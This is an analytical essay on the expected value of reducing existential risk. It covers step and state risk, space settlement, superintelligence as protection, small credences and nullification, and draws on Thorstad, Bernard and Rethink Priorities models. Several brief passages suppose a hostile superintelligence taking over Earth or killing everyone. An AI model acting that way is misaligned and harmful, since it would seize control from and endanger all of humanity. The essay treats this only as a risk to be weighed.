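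A step risk can reverse the advantage of going faster. If the stage ends with an invention that has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of survival falls to 74% at normal speed and 81% at double speed. But if hurrying doubles the invention's risk to 20%, the chance of survival at double speed is only 72%, slightly below the 74% at normal speed.

In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good reply to the view that stopping progress would be perfectly safe, but it doesn't show that governments will buy enough safety to end the danger.

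The choice between speed and caution also depends on whether people can use the extra time to make AI safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's distinction to AI, in a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. Slower AI research adds state risk because the world spends more months at each level of capability, but it also gives safety researchers more time. At the paper's assumed rate, about eight months of safety work would halve the risk per month from then on. If all the danger still lay ahead, that would lower the 75% to 50%, before counting any state risk from the wait. The rate is based on a judgment about the risk, not a measurement, so the model shows what people need to find out about safety research but doesn't establish how productive it is.

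### Settling other planets

A single disaster can kill everyone partly because everyone lives on one planet. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to settle space, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that humanity has no other good prospect of long-term survival.

If the dangers to each settlement were independent, having many settlements would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. Ten settlements that each had a 20% chance of dying out in a century would have about a one in ten million chance of all dying out in the same century. Survivors could also resettle the empty planets. But if a single danger had a 1% chance each century of destroying all ten, the total risk per century could not fall below 1%.

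Thorstad argues that the main dangers would reach every planet people had settled. Settlements would help with asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the combined natural risk at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth would be very unlikely to leave Mars alone, and people who released a virus on Earth might send it to other planets too. Some writers think that settling space would add to the danger by giving people more reasons to fight.

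Distance between stars is better protection, because a virus would take years to arrive, giving the inhabitants time to prepare. Thorstad expects this protection to be many millennia away, which would be too late for a pessimist. It may come sooner, since a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would reach the nearest star in a little over 400 years. If people had safe settlements around other stars within ten centuries, prevention now would be worth 270fv at a later risk of 0.01%. However, an AI can travel at least as fast as people can, so this argument is much stronger for someone who mainly fears pandemics.

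### Superintelligence as protection

Thorstad sets aside a fourth argument in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. This argument is the most important one for people who expect superintelligence soon. They believe that if AI doesn't kill everyone, it will protect people from other catastrophes. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could spot a new virus within hours, keep states from going to war and stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The time of perils might then end within decades.

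People can consistently believe that AI is the greatest danger and that, if humanity survives it, AI will end the period of high risk. A patient can likewise believe that an operation has a 20% chance of killing her and will cure her if it doesn't. Both beliefs about AI follow from expecting it to be extremely powerful. An AI strong enough to defeat every government could probably also stop a terrorist group, if it had that goal.

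However, protecting humanity for ever is harder than killing it once. If someone made one serious attempt a year to kill everyone, the AI would have to stop all but one in a million attempts to keep the risk at 0.01% a century.

The belief also depends on the danger coming from a single step. If companies keep building new kinds of AI, a 20% risk this century might consist of ten steps with a risk of about 2% each, and surviving all ten would not make the eleventh safe. The danger would then end only if an early, well-controlled system prevented anyone from building unsafe ones, or if people found a method of control that worked for every later system.

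*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) divides the case for the time of perils into 18 premises. Five of them concern whether AI would make humanity safe: AI must be able to deal with the other extinction risks, it must be able to stop hostile AI, it must be certain to stay well controlled indefinitely, nobody with bad aims can ever take charge of it, and no unforeseen danger can arise that it cannot handle. Bernard adds that people might have to accept heavy surveillance or give up other freedoms for this protection. If they lost control of their future altogether, that might itself be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity avoided extinction.

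The difference between making AI safe and never building it was small over one century, but it is much larger over many. If a permanent ban left people with a 3% risk per century from pandemics and other dangers, the future of those who survived this century would be worth about 33v. If a safe AI kept the risk at 0.01% per century, that future would be worth 10,000v, about 300 times as much. This argument doesn't apply to a temporary ban, which could give researchers the time they need to make the AI safe.

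### Whether a small credence is enough

A donor who doubts all four arguments can still think prevention is very valuable. Suppose the donor gives a 1% credence to the most favourable case in the table, where the danger ends after this century and the later risk is 0.01%, and a 99% credence to a permanent 20% risk. The expected value of prevention is then about 21fv, of which 20fv comes from the favourable case.

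On the earlier figures for a population of ten billion, cutting this century's risk by 1% would then gain about 210 billion years of life instead of 10 billion. It would compete with the best global health charities at a cost of up to about $21 trillion instead of $1 trillion.

This is a strong reply because it follows from ordinary averaging over uncertain risks, but it makes the argument depend on which future the donor assigns the 1% credence to. A future in which the danger lasts ten centuries contributes 2.7fv. One in which the danger ends this century, but the later risk is 1% instead of 0.01%, contributes only 0.2fv. So the donor needs a 1% credence in a very safe future that starts soon, which is a much more specific claim than that things will improve one day.

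Bernard's premises show how easily such a credence can change. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. In the favourable case, that is still worth 11fv. At 50% each, the chance would be about four in a million, worth less than 0.01fv. Bernard warns against taking these numbers seriously. The premises are not independent, and some are not needed to show that the danger will end, such as those about whether future animals will suffer or whether digital minds matter. If we keep only the five about safety and give each a 50% chance, the chance that all five are true is about 3%, worth about 60fv.

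History gives some reason not to go much lower. Our species has lasted about 3,000 centuries. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a century, it would have had only a 5% chance of lasting so long, so the risk was probably very low until recently. This is imperfect evidence, since people can look back only if their ancestors survived, but it suggests that high risk is unusual and that a return to low risk would have a precedent. But nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Still, nobody knows enough about the technology of the year 3000 to be 99% sure that the risk will stay high. It is less clear that the remaining 1% should all go to a risk as low as 0.01%.

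Even a donor who accepts the 1% may not want to act on it. Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by one part in 10,000, from 20% to 19.998%. It has a one in 50,000 chance of preventing extinction this century, and a one in five million chance of preventing it and having the safe future follow, which is where most of the project's value comes from. Bernard notes that people who rely on this reasoning must be comfortable letting small probabilities of vast benefits decide what they do.

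Ignoring all small probabilities isn't attractive either, because it would often mean ignoring votes and donations, which rarely change a large outcome. But expected value reasoning gives no obvious threshold below which to ignore a probability. A comment on one of Rethink Priorities' reports, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, explains how uncertainty about the later risk can make the expected value infinite. Suppose a donor gives a credence of one half to a later risk of 1%, one quarter to 0.5%, one eighth to 0.25%, and so on without end. Each possibility is half as likely as the one before but implies a future twice as long. Each therefore adds about 50v, and the total has no limit. This result is probably stronger evidence that the donor's credences are weak than that the future has infinite value.

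Christian Tarsney raises a different problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, which is that later events may cancel what we achieve now by bringing the world to the same condition whatever we do. For example, people might prevent extinction this century only for an unrelated disaster to kill everyone in the next, though that possibility is already counted as part of the later risk. The world might also recover without our help. Bernard mentions that if humanity died out, aliens with values similar to ours might settle the space we would have settled, in which case our survival would have added much less.

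A small chance of nullification has a large effect over long periods. Suppose the later risk of extinction is 0.01% a century, and each century also carries a 1% chance that some event wipes out the difference our survival made. The value of surviving this century then falls from 10,000v to about 99v, and the gain from prevention falls from 2,000fv to about 20fv. A 1% credence in the favourable case would be worth only about 0.2fv.

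A 1% chance per century that the effect is undone seems far too high for preventing extinction, since aliens or a new intelligent species would have to take our place. It may be too low for a law or a new institution, because their effects usually fade. Tarsney's point is therefore a stronger objection to most lasting improvements than to preventing extinction.

### Which assumptions matter most

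In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán compared 20 combinations of assumptions, measuring time in years instead of centuries. The table shows some of the results for an action that cuts extinction risk by one part in 10,000 for five years. The unit is one year of a world like that of 2023, with about eight billion people.

| Extinction risk | Each year equally valuable | Value grows cubically | Value rises quickly, then levels off |
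|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| High, then low for good | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Falls gradually to a fixed level | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |

The action's value depends most on how the world's value grows over time. In a time of perils, the action is worth about six million times as much with cubic growth as with constant value (the report's text gives 11 million, which doesn't match its table). The end of the danger also matters far more when growth arrives late. It makes the action about 18 times as valuable with constant value, and about 160,000 times as valuable with cubic growth. In the last column, where the world becomes far more valuable early on, it makes the action only about 48 times as valuable, because more of the benefit comes before a permanent risk would be likely to have caused extinction.

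If AI isn't the last great danger, and humanity faces another 20% risk of extinction much later, the value of the action falls by only about 18%, because humanity would still have an 80% chance of surviving the second period if it survived the first. Ten such periods would lower the value much more, since humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving them all.

The value of an action also depends on how long it keeps the risk down. In a time of perils with constant value, an effect that lasts 50 years is worth 50 times as much as one that lasts a year. Extending the effect from 50 years to 500 multiplies its value by only 2.3. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions have large effects for more than 50 years.

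Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, which summarises the work, concludes that preventing extinction has vast value only in certain scenarios. That seems right. The summary also suggests that a minuscule credence in one scenario cannot overshadow the rest, because all 20 scenarios give finite values. Finite values avoid the problem of infinite value, but one of them can still be large enough to dominate at a tiny credence. In the table, a credence of one in a million in the time of perils with cubic growth contributes about 0.055, six times the whole value of the action in a time of perils without growth.

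### Lasting improvements if the danger ends

A safe future also raises the value of work unrelated to AI. Suppose a reform makes every century better by g for as long as humanity lasts, and AI is the only extinction risk this century. If that risk is a and the risk in each later century is s, the reform is worth g(1 − a)/s. The table also gives the reform's value if its effects last only ten centuries.

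| AI risk this century | How long the reform lasts | Later risk 20% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | as long as humanity | 4g | 8,000g |
| 1% | as long as humanity | 4.95g | 9,900g |
| 20% | ten centuries | 3.6g | 8g |
| 1% | ten centuries | 4.4g | 9.9g |

High AI risk now lowers the value of the reform by about a fifth in every case. The level of risk in later centuries changes the value of a permanent reform 2,000-fold, but that of a ten-century reform only about twofold. Even if AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone this century, a permanent reform would be worth 1,000g if later centuries were safe. That is about 200 times its value if AI were nearly harmless but later centuries were dangerous.

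A donor choosing between a permanent reform and preventing extinction doesn't need to know the later risk, s. Cutting this century's AI risk, a, by a fraction f gains f × a × v/s, and the reform's value is also divided by s, so s cancels out. The earlier comparison was between a reform that makes every century 0.1% better and a safety project that cuts this century's risk by 1%. Its break-even point, an AI risk of about 9%, is therefore the same whether humanity later faces a 20% risk in every century or almost none. The later risk does matter if the reform's effects fade. If they fade after ten centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, the safety project is better at any AI risk above about 0.01%.
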